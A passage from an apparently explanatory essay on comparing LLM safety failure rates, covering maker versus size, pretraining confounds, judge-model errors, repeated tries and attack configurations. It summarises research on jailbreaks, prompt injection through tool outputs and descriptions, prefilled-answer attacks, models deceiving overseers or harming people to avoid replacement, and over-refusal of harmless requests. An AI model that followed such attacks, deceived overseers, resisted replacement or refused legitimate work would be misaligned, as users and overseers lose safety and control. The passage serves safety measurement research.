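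Diep then measured how well different facts about a model predict disclosure. For yes-or-no outcomes, the counterpart of the squared error is called deviance, and a measure like R-squared compares a regression's deviance, *D*, with that of a regression that uses no information, *D*₀:

R² = 1 − *D* / *D*₀

Diep started with a regression that used only the role and the question, then added either the parameter count or the model's identity. The adjustment for flexibility has the same form as the one for makers, but *n* is now the number of responses.

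| Information used | Number of coefficients | Adjusted gain in fit |
|---|---|---|
| Role and question only | 6 | – |
| Plus parameter count | 10 | 0.012 |
| Plus model identity | 66 | 0.380 |

Diep's contrast looks even clearer than Failure-First's, and the scores are much more comparable because the models were tested with the same questions, hosting company and settings. But disclosure is a different behaviour from refusing harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest disclosure rate of the 16 models, 2.8%, although Kharinaev and colleagues found that it answered 93.1% of their hard safety questions safely. Diep's result is evidence about how one kind of honesty varies among models, and it may not apply to the safety failures in the claim.

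The 12,800 responses also make the evidence about size look stronger than it is. That evidence comes from only 16 models, and thousands of extra responses from them don't show what a seventeenth would do. With so many responses, the adjustment also barely penalizes the 60 coefficients that identity adds, because it multiplies the unexplained part by only 12,799 / 12,733, or about 1.005. If Diep had used one average per model, identity would have fitted all 16 averages perfectly, leaving nothing to estimate an error from.

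More fundamentally, a model's identity includes its size. Anyone who knows that a model is Llama 3.1 8B also knows that it has 8 billion parameters. Before adjustment, a regression with a separate level for every model can never fit worse than one that uses only their sizes, so the better fit for identity was expected.

The gain of 0.380 is therefore best read as a measure of how much the models differ for any reason, and the 0.012, about 3% of that gain, as the part that follows size. This small share suggests that size was a poor guide to disclosure in this sample. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between size and disclosure was 0.240 (p = 0.370), but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.65.

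Diep didn't group the models by maker, but the published averages can be grouped that way. Differences between the seven makers account for about 70% of the variance in disclosure. Chance alone would produce 40% on average (6/15), and the adjusted share is about 50%. An F-test gives F(6, 9) ≈ 3.5 and p ≈ 0.05. This is better evidence that makers matter than Failure-First's 65.3%, though it concerns a different behaviour.

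Most of the remaining variation is within two companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek-V3 disclosed in 74.2% of responses and DeepSeek-R1 in 17.6%, although both have 671 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B disclosed in 73.0% of responses in its Instruct version and 24.4% in its Thinking version. In both pairs, the model that reasons at length before answering disclosed less. Neither maker nor size can explain these gaps, which are about 57 and 49 points, compared with a maximum of about 71 points between any two of the 16 models.

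### Why "maker" doesn't mean "alignment training"

Even if a much larger study gave makers an adjusted share of 65% and size a share of 1%, it wouldn't show that alignment training explains the differences. Companies also differ in everything else that shapes a model, from the pretraining text to the settings it runs under. The maker's identity includes all of these differences, so the regression can't separate the effect of alignment training from the rest.

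The same problem would arise with hospitals. Which hospital a patient goes to might predict survival much better than the hospital's number of beds, but that wouldn't prove that the hospitals with the highest survival rates have better surgeons, since their patients might be healthier to begin with.

Diep rightly calls identity a "bundled observational predictor" and leaves open which of the bundled differences matter. Failure-First also calls provider identity "a proxy variable" that captures everything a company does beyond adding parameters. But nearly all its examples are about safety, such as training methods and tests by people who try to break the model, and it then concludes that investment in safety training is what matters.

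Failure-First didn't measure that investment in safety examples, hours of training or money spent. Instead, it calls a company "over-invested" in safety if its models fail less often than their sizes predict, and "under-invested" if they fail more often. Because the failure rates are its only evidence of investment, it can't use investment to explain them.

Correcting for size barely changes these labels because the fitted line is nearly flat. It predicts a success rate of about 25% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 22% for one with 671 billion. Google's score of 16.3 points below prediction therefore mostly reflects that its models failed less often than average.

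The share of safety variation explained by maker could also understate the importance of alignment training. If a company trains two of its models very differently for safety, the difference between them counts as variation within a maker. In the extreme case, if every company released one carefully trained model and one carelessly trained one, alignment training could explain all the differences between models and maker could explain none. The share explained by maker is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share explained by alignment training.

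If a model's maker strongly predicted its safety, a buyer could still use that to predict the safety of an untested model without knowing why the maker's earlier models were safe, provided that the maker keeps doing the same things. A developer who wants to make a model safer would need to know the reason.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

To find out what a factor does, a researcher has to change it and keep everything else the same. Each of the three explanations calls for a different experiment:

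| Factor | Keep the same | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The trained weights | The number of bits, or the method of rounding |
| Size | The pretraining text and the whole post-training recipe | The parameter count |
| Alignment training | The base model and the rest of post-training | The alignment data or method |

The quantization experiment is the easiest to run and has the fewest confounds. Anyone can download a model, store the same weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and send the same prompts to each version. This requires no training, and any consistent change in the failure rate must come from the quantization.

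Size is much harder to isolate, because each size requires training a new model. Models from one family come close to differing only in size, but developers don't always train them identically, and some training settings have to change with size for training to work well. The test conditions must also match. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports a safety gap between small and large models, but acknowledges that its design can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how the models were run, because hosting companies applied their own default settings to some of them. It says that running one model both ways would have separated the two effects, but that this wasn't done.

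An experiment on alignment training trains copies of one base model differently. One copy might get the usual post-training data and another the same data without the safety examples. The researcher should replace the missing examples with harmless ones so that both copies get the same amount of training. If the copies' failure rates then differ several-fold, alignment training can produce gaps as large as those between real models.

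These experiments show what each factor can do on its own, but the effect of one factor may depend on another. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), researchers at FAR AI varied both size and training. They attacked models by adding strings of text to inputs such as spam emails, which a human reader would still recognize as spam. Among models whose training had included attacks, larger ones resisted clearly better. Size made little difference among models trained only on ordinary data, so a researcher who tested only those would have concluded that size hardly matters.

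Statisticians call this an interaction, and it can leave the question of which factor matters more without a single answer. Here are invented failure rates for two alignment recipes at two sizes:

| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe 1 | 10% | 8% |
| Recipe 2 | 30% | 14% |

Changing the recipe changes the failure rate by 20 points at 8 billion parameters, but by only 6 at 70 billion. The larger size lowers the failure rate by 2 points under Recipe 1 and by 16 under Recipe 2. A company using Recipe 2 with a 70B model would therefore see a bigger change from switching to the smaller size than from switching recipes. If it used Recipe 2 with an 8B model, switching recipes would make the bigger change.

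Only a crossed experiment, which tests every combination of the factors, can reveal such a pattern. It also needs several training runs for each combination. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe can produce models with different failure rates. If repeated runs of Recipe 1 at 70B gave rates anywhere from 5% to 15%, the 6-point difference between the recipes at that size could be due to chance. Sending more prompts to one finished model would measure that model more precisely, but it wouldn't show how another run would have turned out.

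A modest version might combine three alignment recipes with three model sizes and repeat each combination three times, for 27 runs of post-training. Testing precision would require no extra training, since the researcher could quantize each finished model and test it again. The researcher could also save money by pretraining only one base model of each size, but the experiment then could not measure how much the result depends on chance in pretraining.

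## What else differs between two models of the same size and precision?

Two finished models of the same size and precision usually also differ in their pretraining text, internal design, release date, the earlier models they derive from, their developers' goals, and the software around them. In controlled experiments that hold alignment training fixed, some of these differences change failure rates several-fold. There is little direct evidence that others affect failure rates, but they still make it harder to attribute a safety gap to alignment training.

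### Harmful text in pretraining

A model gets both knowledge and habits from its pretraining text, so developers may filter out dangerous material, rewrite it, or add examples of good behaviour. None of this is alignment training as defined above, because it happens before post-training.

Filtering training data works best for keeping knowledge out of a model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without text on potentially dangerous biology. On the harder of two tests of this biology, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering remained largely effective even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. But the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

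O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not a general willingness to comply. If so, its effect on the failure rate depends on the scoring. Suppose a filtered model agrees to help with a bioweapon but gets the biology wrong. This would count as a failure if the judge model scores willingness, but not if it scores whether the instructions are usable. The evidence is mixed even for removing knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on OpenAI's GPT-OSS in which filtering was ineffective.

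For refusals, the most informative experiment is by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web text. Before any post-training, the ordinary model had an attack success rate of 44% and the safety-pretrained one 11%. All the models then got nearly the same post-training, which included refusals, and their rates dropped to almost zero. The gap returned when the researchers trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety:

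| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The full method also added warning tags to harmful text, which lowered the rate to 8.4%. Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe, probably because it never learned to recognize what it should refuse. Part of the improvement came from refusals, which are ordinary alignment data moved to an earlier stage of training. Counting them as alignment training would make it easier to defend the claim that alignment training explains safety differences better than size or quantization, but it would also change what the claim means.

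Several of the same researchers later varied when the safety text first appeared. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that base models were safest when the safety text was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and least safe when trained only on harmless text. But including it from the beginning worked best when the models generated answers with a search method that discards continuations likely to turn harmful. A later start also meant less safety text in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing.

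Harmless text can also teach harmful skills. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented a small world of drugs and their effects, and removed every sentence from the training text that named a drug as a way to cause a given harm. The remaining text still listed each drug's side effects, so the model could infer which drug would cause a given harm. It refused direct requests, but one kind of attack succeeded 30.6% of the time. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

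Li and colleagues also compared three 1.7-billion-parameter models with different pretraining. After post-training, all three refused nearly every direct request and differed only under attack. Together with the result from Maini and colleagues, this suggests that alignment training can override the effects of pretraining data, at least for plain requests to small models. However, a test on which every model scores close to zero would hide a several-fold difference between them. Pretraining also remains a serious alternative explanation for gaps under attack and for gaps between models given further training, such as the Llama model that DeepSeek distilled.

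### A difference that ordinary tests miss

Two models can look equally safe after the first stage of post-training and then respond differently to the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics, or harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse, and the same preference training.

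After fine-tuning, the copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, ability and instruction-following. Preference training on general data then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the copy trained on web pages just before fine-tuning, and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on the safety text just before fine-tuning. The other four copies had little or no protection against this drop, and the safety text helped only if it came last.

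This is strong evidence that pretraining can affect the outcome of identical post-training, because the researchers repeated the later stages three times and found a similar pattern in a second model family. But the effect may be small in commercial models. The 500 million tokens were about 1% of the model's earlier training data, and the protection almost disappeared when they were a much smaller fraction, as they would be for a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

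### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also includes news, fiction and research about AI, from which a model may learn how an AI is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by asking 6.9-billion-parameter models to choose between good and bad behavior, such as whether to deceive an overseer. The ordinary base model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Making about 1% of the training text invented documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate to 9%. Removing most text about AI lowered it only to 31%.

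The gap persisted after both models received the same post-training. When the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message) asked for good behaviour, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the other model 9%. But the safety examples in the post-training were mostly about misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. Alignment training aimed at those behaviours might have closed more of the gap.

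OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents during "midtraining", a stage between pretraining and post-training. After training in reasoning, the model did better on questions like those of Tice and colleagues, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, it behaved about as well as a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither kind of document. On tasks that involved tools, the models did not differ significantly on average. The effect of such documents may therefore be mostly limited to situations that resemble them.

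Other developers use midtraining to explain their own rules, which blurs the line between pretraining and alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of good behaviour, and then on conversations that followed it. In tests where an AI agent could harm people to avoid being replaced, the combination cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. When the conversations showed only answers without reasoning, neither stage alone reduced misbehaviour nearly as much. The same fine-tuning can therefore have very different results depending on what the model was trained on just before.

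A little fine-tuning can undo a lot of midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter when they assign ships, even if it costs more. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the ship the charter required was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation. This supports the view that post-training dominates when it conflicts with midtraining, but the task was artificial and did not involve refusing harmful requests.

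### Architecture and reasoning

Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, point out that the safety of a mixture-of-experts model depends on which of its parts are active, so a prompt that avoids activating the parts important for safety could weaken refusals. Architecture can therefore affect how well alignment training holds up. Meng and colleagues studied only mixture-of-experts models, so their results don't show whether dense models are safer.

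Reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to notice that a request is harmful, but also another place to write harmful content. In the Huawei results, turning on reasoning, which is a setting rather than a form of training, tripled Qwen3-32B's failure rate. Training a model to reason is post-training, but it counts as alignment training only if the reasoning is about how to behave.

The side effects of reasoning training vary. Distillation on R1's reasoning made a Llama model much less safe, but in the experiment at OpenAI, training on mathematics, coding and similar questions, without any safety data, improved scores on all but one of the conversational alignment tests. When the training examples include reasoning about good behaviour, the benefit also depends on the model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuning on such examples without the earlier documents left misbehaviour at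 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and 14% in Qwen3-32B. Even relevant reasoning doesn't guarantee good behaviour. One of the models that Baines and colleagues trained sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose profit.

### Shared ancestry and release date

Many models descend from the same base model or learned from the same teacher. Two descendants of one base model have the same pretraining, which makes them useful to compare in an experiment. But related models aren't independent evidence in a survey. If ten of 30 models come from one base model with an unusual weakness, the survey may count that weakness ten times.

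A model's name may not reveal which other models it was derived from. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution. In *PsychoSafe*, for example, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on refusals written by people and on reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The fine-tuned model refused almost all the requests it should have refused, but neither Alibaba's training nor the model's size explains that. Some developers also distil small models from larger ones in the same family, so size and origin can vary together.

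Distillation counts as alignment training when its purpose is to pass on safe behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered the pretraining text, trained one teacher for ability and another for safety, and distilled both teachers into the model. If that model proved safer than a rival of the same size, an outsider couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the filter and how much from the safety teacher.

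Release date is a proxy for other differences that affect safety. Newer models may have had better alignment training, but they are also trained on newer text, which may include discussions of AI safety, published jailbreaks and the test prompts. Researchers can't vary release date while holding training fixed, so a trend towards safer models over time doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

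### What the developer wanted

A model may comply with a harmful request because its training failed, or because its developer didn't train it to refuse. Some developers expect the businesses that use their models to add their own safeguards. A high failure rate may therefore reflect what the developer chose to train the model to do, rather than poor training.

Cisco, which sells security products for AI, found some evidence of this when it tested eight open-weight models in 2025. Multi-turn attacks, which work towards a harmful answer over several messages, succeeded 25.9% of the time against Google's Gemma 3 1B and 92.8% against Mistral Large 2. Against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, their success rate was about 70 percentage points higher than that of single-message attacks. Meta's documents put developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", while Google's mention "rigorous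 safety protocols".

Cisco infers that developers' approaches to alignment "may factor into" their models' resistance to jailbreaks. That caution is appropriate, although Cisco also writes in a heading that the approach "drives" the gaps. The eight models differ in more than policy. Gemma was by far the smallest, so it may have been less able to follow a long attack or give a useful answer, and Mistral Large 2 was the oldest. Comparing a few sentences from company documents with test results can suggest an explanation, but it can't separate the effect of policy from the effects of size, age or training methods.

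Alignment training could explain the gap even if the two companies had different policies. Suppose Meta chose lighter safety training because it wanted deployers to decide how strict the model should be. If giving Llama Google's alignment training would have closed the gap, then training explains the gap, even though policy led to the difference in training. But the difference in policy would undermine the conclusion that Meta's researchers were worse at alignment.

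A tester could score each model against both a common standard and its developer's published policy. A model that fails only the common standard was trained toward a different target, while one that fails both was probably trained inadequately. This test requires a published policy, but according to Cisco, the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't address safety or security.

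### What surrounds the weights

A model with the same weights can behave differently depending on its prompt and the software around it. Barmina and colleagues gave the original Qwen3.5-27B either a one-line system prompt or a long one on how to refuse supportively. On 500 sensitive requests, the long prompt raised the average quality score of the responses from about 72 to 92 out of 100. The score also counts psychological support and referrals to outside help, so the increase doesn't show how much the failure rate changed.

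The chat template is the fixed format that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Anyone who runs a model locally can change the template, or write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. Writing the first words was the attack that succeeded 30.6% of the time in the invented drug world of *Beyond Safe Data*. The researchers tried two openings, one of which was just the word "the", and counted the more successful one. A tester who accidentally uses the wrong template might also weaken a model's refusals, though the experiment doesn't measure that.

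External filters can also make a closed service look safer than a model run from downloaded weights, so Artificial Analysis records the filters' refusals separately from the model's own.

Many products also supply documents for the model to use. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) tested 34 locally run models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. It counted a wrong answer as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement.

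| What the model received | Correct answers | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| A clinician's explanation ("clean evidence") | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Passages from one search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% |

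Clean evidence cut high-risk errors by more than three-quarters, with no change to any model's training, size or precision. But the clinician who wrote the evidence knew the right answer, so the figure is an upper limit on what good evidence could do. Automatic search, which a hospital could use in practice, only reduced the errors from 12.0% to about 10%. Asking eight of the models the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer barely helped.

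The six conditions accounted for 45% of the variance in high-risk errors, model family for 8%, and the interaction between the two for another 4%. Size could still matter, because the remaining 43% covers everything else, including size differences within families. The condition's share also depends on the choice of conditions, two of which nearly gave the model the answer. Wind and colleagues call their analysis of scale descriptive, because the models also differ in pretraining data, architecture and alignment. Good evidence helped much more than any of the automatic methods, and it reduced the typical spread in high-risk error rates within a family from 3.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

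These errors also differ from the failures in most safety tests. A model that misreads a scan usually lacks knowledge, which training it to refuse harmful requests wouldn't supply. The conditions can't explain the differences between models in this study either, since the study tested every model under all six. They would confound a comparison between a product that searches for evidence and one that doesn't.

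### Where each confound arises

An experiment can hold most of these differences fixed, but a survey of finished models can usually control only the test conditions.

| Confound | Comparisons in which it is present | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining text | Models with different base models, including most pairs from different developers | Post-train copies of one base model, taken after any midtraining |
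| Architecture | Dense models against mixtures of experts, and most pairs from different developers | Use one design, or copies of one base model |
| Reasoning | Reasoning models against others, and hybrid models in different modes | Give both models the same reasoning training, test them in the same mode, and score reasoning and final answers separately |
| Shared ancestry and distillation | Surveys that count related models as independent, and distilled models against their originals | Group models by ancestry in surveys, and use the same teacher and data in experiments |
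| Release date | Surveys that mix generations of models | Compare models released at about the same time, using prompts written after all of them |
| Developer's policy | Models from different developers | Train both models to one written policy, or score each against its own policy as well |
| System prompt and chat template | Models tested through different services or programs | Use the same system prompt, and the template each model was trained with |
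| External filters | Closed services against downloaded weights | Remove the filters, or put the same filter around both models |
| Supplied evidence | Finished products, such as medical assistants with and without search | Give both models the same documents |

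## Can the failure rates of different models be compared?

Two models' failure rates are comparable only if the tests measure the same thing equally well. Otherwise the measurement alone can create a gap between equally safe models, or shrink or reverse a real gap.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail this condition. They draw a parallel with drug trials, where nobody would call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Comparisons of attack success rates often contain similar mismatches, and published reports rarely give enough detail for readers to notice them.

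### The same quantity and the same prompts

An attack success rate estimates a probability that the tester has to define first. The definition must cover what counts as an unsafe response, which range of harmful requests the prompts represent, and the test conditions, such as the number of tries. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates are comparable if their definitions match and each test measures its probability accurately.

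Comparing two models' failure rates requires giving both the same prompts, and those prompts must be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, to which Llama 2 7B Chat gave supposedly unsafe answers 31% of the time and Vicuna 7B 52%. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten on political activities asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's usage policy. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore reflect how readily they answer harmless questions.

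### Errors by the judge model

Most testers use a judge model to label responses, and its mistakes change the measured failure rate in a predictable way. If *p* is the true failure rate, *c* the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then on average:

measured rate = *c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, which sounds good. Two models have true failure rates of 2% and 6%:

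| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 6% |
| Unsafe responses caught | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Measured failure rate | 6.7% | 10.1% |

False alarms make the threefold gap look like a 1.5-fold gap. They account for nearly three-quarters of Model A's measured failures, because the model gives so many safe responses that the judge can mislabel. False alarms distort comparisons between the safest models the most.

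A tester who knows *c* and *f* can reverse the calculation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*p* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For Model A this gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. But the tester has to estimate *c* and *f* by having people label some of the responses. With 200 safe responses, an estimate of 5% for *f* has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Model A's corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5.5%. That range is too wide to tell whether Model B fails three times as often.

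The correction also assumes that the tester knows the judge's error rates for each model. A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce different failure rates for them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. They also mention a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely for harmful behaviour, a mistake rare with other models.

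Correcting one model's results with a judge's error rates measured on another model's answers can make the results less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, *c* − *f* for one judge was 0.18 with Gemma's answers and 0.53 with Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The judges were assessing correctness rather than harm, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

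### How reliable judges are in practice

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four safety judges against 6,642 human labels of responses from four models under several kinds of attack. When half the responses were harmful and half harmless, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. On responses to plain harmful prompts, one judge's accuracy was as low as 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and as high as 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

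These figures apply only to responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. That leaves out most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. But a reported attack success rate counts the flagged responses, and by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. The paper prints 78%, which is the share of harmless ones. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some prompts nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong label.

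The choice of judge can also change one model's rate tenfold. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and had two judges label the responses. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. Across the study, the over-refusal rates based on the two judges' labels were almost perfectly correlated (0.990), but the harmful compliance rates were only weakly correlated (0.356). The judges disagreed most about partial help and answers with disclaimers.

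Small judges can miss serious failures. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, a judge with 4 billion parameters rated 44% of severe failures as minor or harmless, using a GPT-5 judge's ratings as the reference. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time. A tester comparing two models should therefore have people check a sample of responses from each, and publish the judge's error rates for both.

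### One try or many

A model that fails on 1% of tries will fail at least once in 100 independent tries with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Both numbers appear in the literature as attack success rates. Repeated tries also shrink the ratio between models:

| | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Model that fails 3% of the time | 3% | 26% | 95% |
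| Ratio | 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance of an unsafe answer on each try. If a model always fails on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest, its failure rate stays at 1% no matter how many times the tester repeats them. Two models with the same failure rate on one try can therefore have very different rates over 100 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of two attack methods with reported success rates of 31% and 89%. The 31% was based on one response per prompt, while the 89% was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 responses. Even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. To show the effect of repetition alone, they sent the 160 prompts mentioned above to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a setting that makes responses more random. The model gave at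 least one supposedly unsafe answer to 83% of the prompts, compared with the published 31% for one try, although different judges produced the two figures.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, independently each time, a model that never fails still has a 99% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 tries. A tester who wants to know what a persistent attacker could achieve therefore has to check the flagged responses by hand.

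### Different settings and different rankings

The published success rate of an attack method often comes from the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried nine settings of one method on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The best setting succeeded on 69% of the prompts, and the average across settings was 39.7%. Different settings succeeded on different prompts, and at least one setting succeeded on 88% of the prompts.

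They also ran 36 settings of a second method on models that include a pair of similar size:

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all settings | 15.9% | 2.7% | 5.9 |
| Most successful setting | 81% | 17% | 4.8 |
| Prompts on which any setting succeeded | 100% | 43% | 2.3 |

The same responses can give a sixfold or a twofold gap, depending on how the tester combines them. Llama is safer in every row, so the choice of method affects only the size of the gap here.

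For agents, the ranking of models can change even if the text of the attack stays the same. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 6,830 attempts. It put identical malicious text in either a tool's output or the tool's description, both of which an agent reads. Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models (45%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so a model's rank in one test barely predicts its rank in the other.

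Some of the reversals were large. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. Sakib and colleagues tested eight models on 175 pairs of tasks and attacks and the other five on 403, so some comparisons between models don't rest on the same tasks. But they tested each model on the same pairs through both the output and the description, so the different numbers of pairs can't explain the reversals for Gemini and GPT-4.1.

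### Weak models that look safe

A model may avoid doing harm because it can't follow the request. Its low failure rate still makes its users safer, but the rate isn't the result of alignment training and may rise as soon as the developer makes the model more capable.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separated the two explanations for agents that operate phones. They collected 700 moments at which the next tap could do harm, such as approving a payment that the user hadn't authorized. They then counted how often each agent took a safe action, took an unsafe one, or did nothing relevant. The last row is calculated from their figures:

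| | AutoGLM 9B | MAI-UI 8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 19.0% | 17.4% | 62.0% |
| Unsafe action | 9.5% | 28.5% | 10.4% |
| Nothing relevant | 71.5% | 54.1% | 27.6% |
| Unsafe share of relevant actions | 33% | 62% | 14% |

AutoGLM took unsafe actions slightly less often than Gemini overall, but when it did something relevant, it chose the unsafe action more than twice as often as Gemini did. Counting only the cases where the agent did something relevant also shrinks the gap between AutoGLM and MAI-UI, which are about the same size, from threefold to less than twofold. The last row is an imperfect comparison, because each agent may have acted at different moments, perhaps easier ones.

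The same problem can make a newer model look worse. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in 79.6% of cases and its predecessor V3 in 72.4%. But V3 was unable to do the task in 26.1% of cases, and V3.2 in 13.8%. If none of those cases were also counted as harmful, V3 did harm in about 98% of the remaining cases and V3.2 in about 92%.

Chat models have this problem too, especially outside English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests that they had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% of the harmless responses it audited were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the models blamed language difficulties or produced something unusable. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models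 that read images, where a better understanding of the prompt went with a higher attack success rate.

Testers can check whether a model has the skills to carry out a harmful task by giving it a harmless one of the same kind and difficulty. *SEAM* (2026) paired each hazardous task with a matching harmless one for agents that operate computers. The open-weight and flagship agents completed between 91.8% and 99.6% of the harmless tasks, so they clearly had the necessary skills, and they carried out the harm in 17.5% to 91.6% of the hazardous tasks. Five proprietary configurations carried out the harm at most 3.6% of the time, but they also completed fewer of the harmless tasks, so their low rate of harm may come partly from doing less overall.

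### Models that refuse too much

Over-refusal distorts comparisons in a similar way, because a model can have a low failure rate by being more cautious in general, without having learned which requests are harmful.

The remedy is to pair harmful prompts with harmless ones that use similar words. XSTest, one of the test sets that Al Hasan and Biswas used, includes the question of how to kill a Python process. Llama 2 refused to answer, on the grounds that it couldn't give instructions for killing "any living being, including a Python process." A model that recognizes harm should refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones.

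Here are their results for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on another test set, OR-Bench:

| | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

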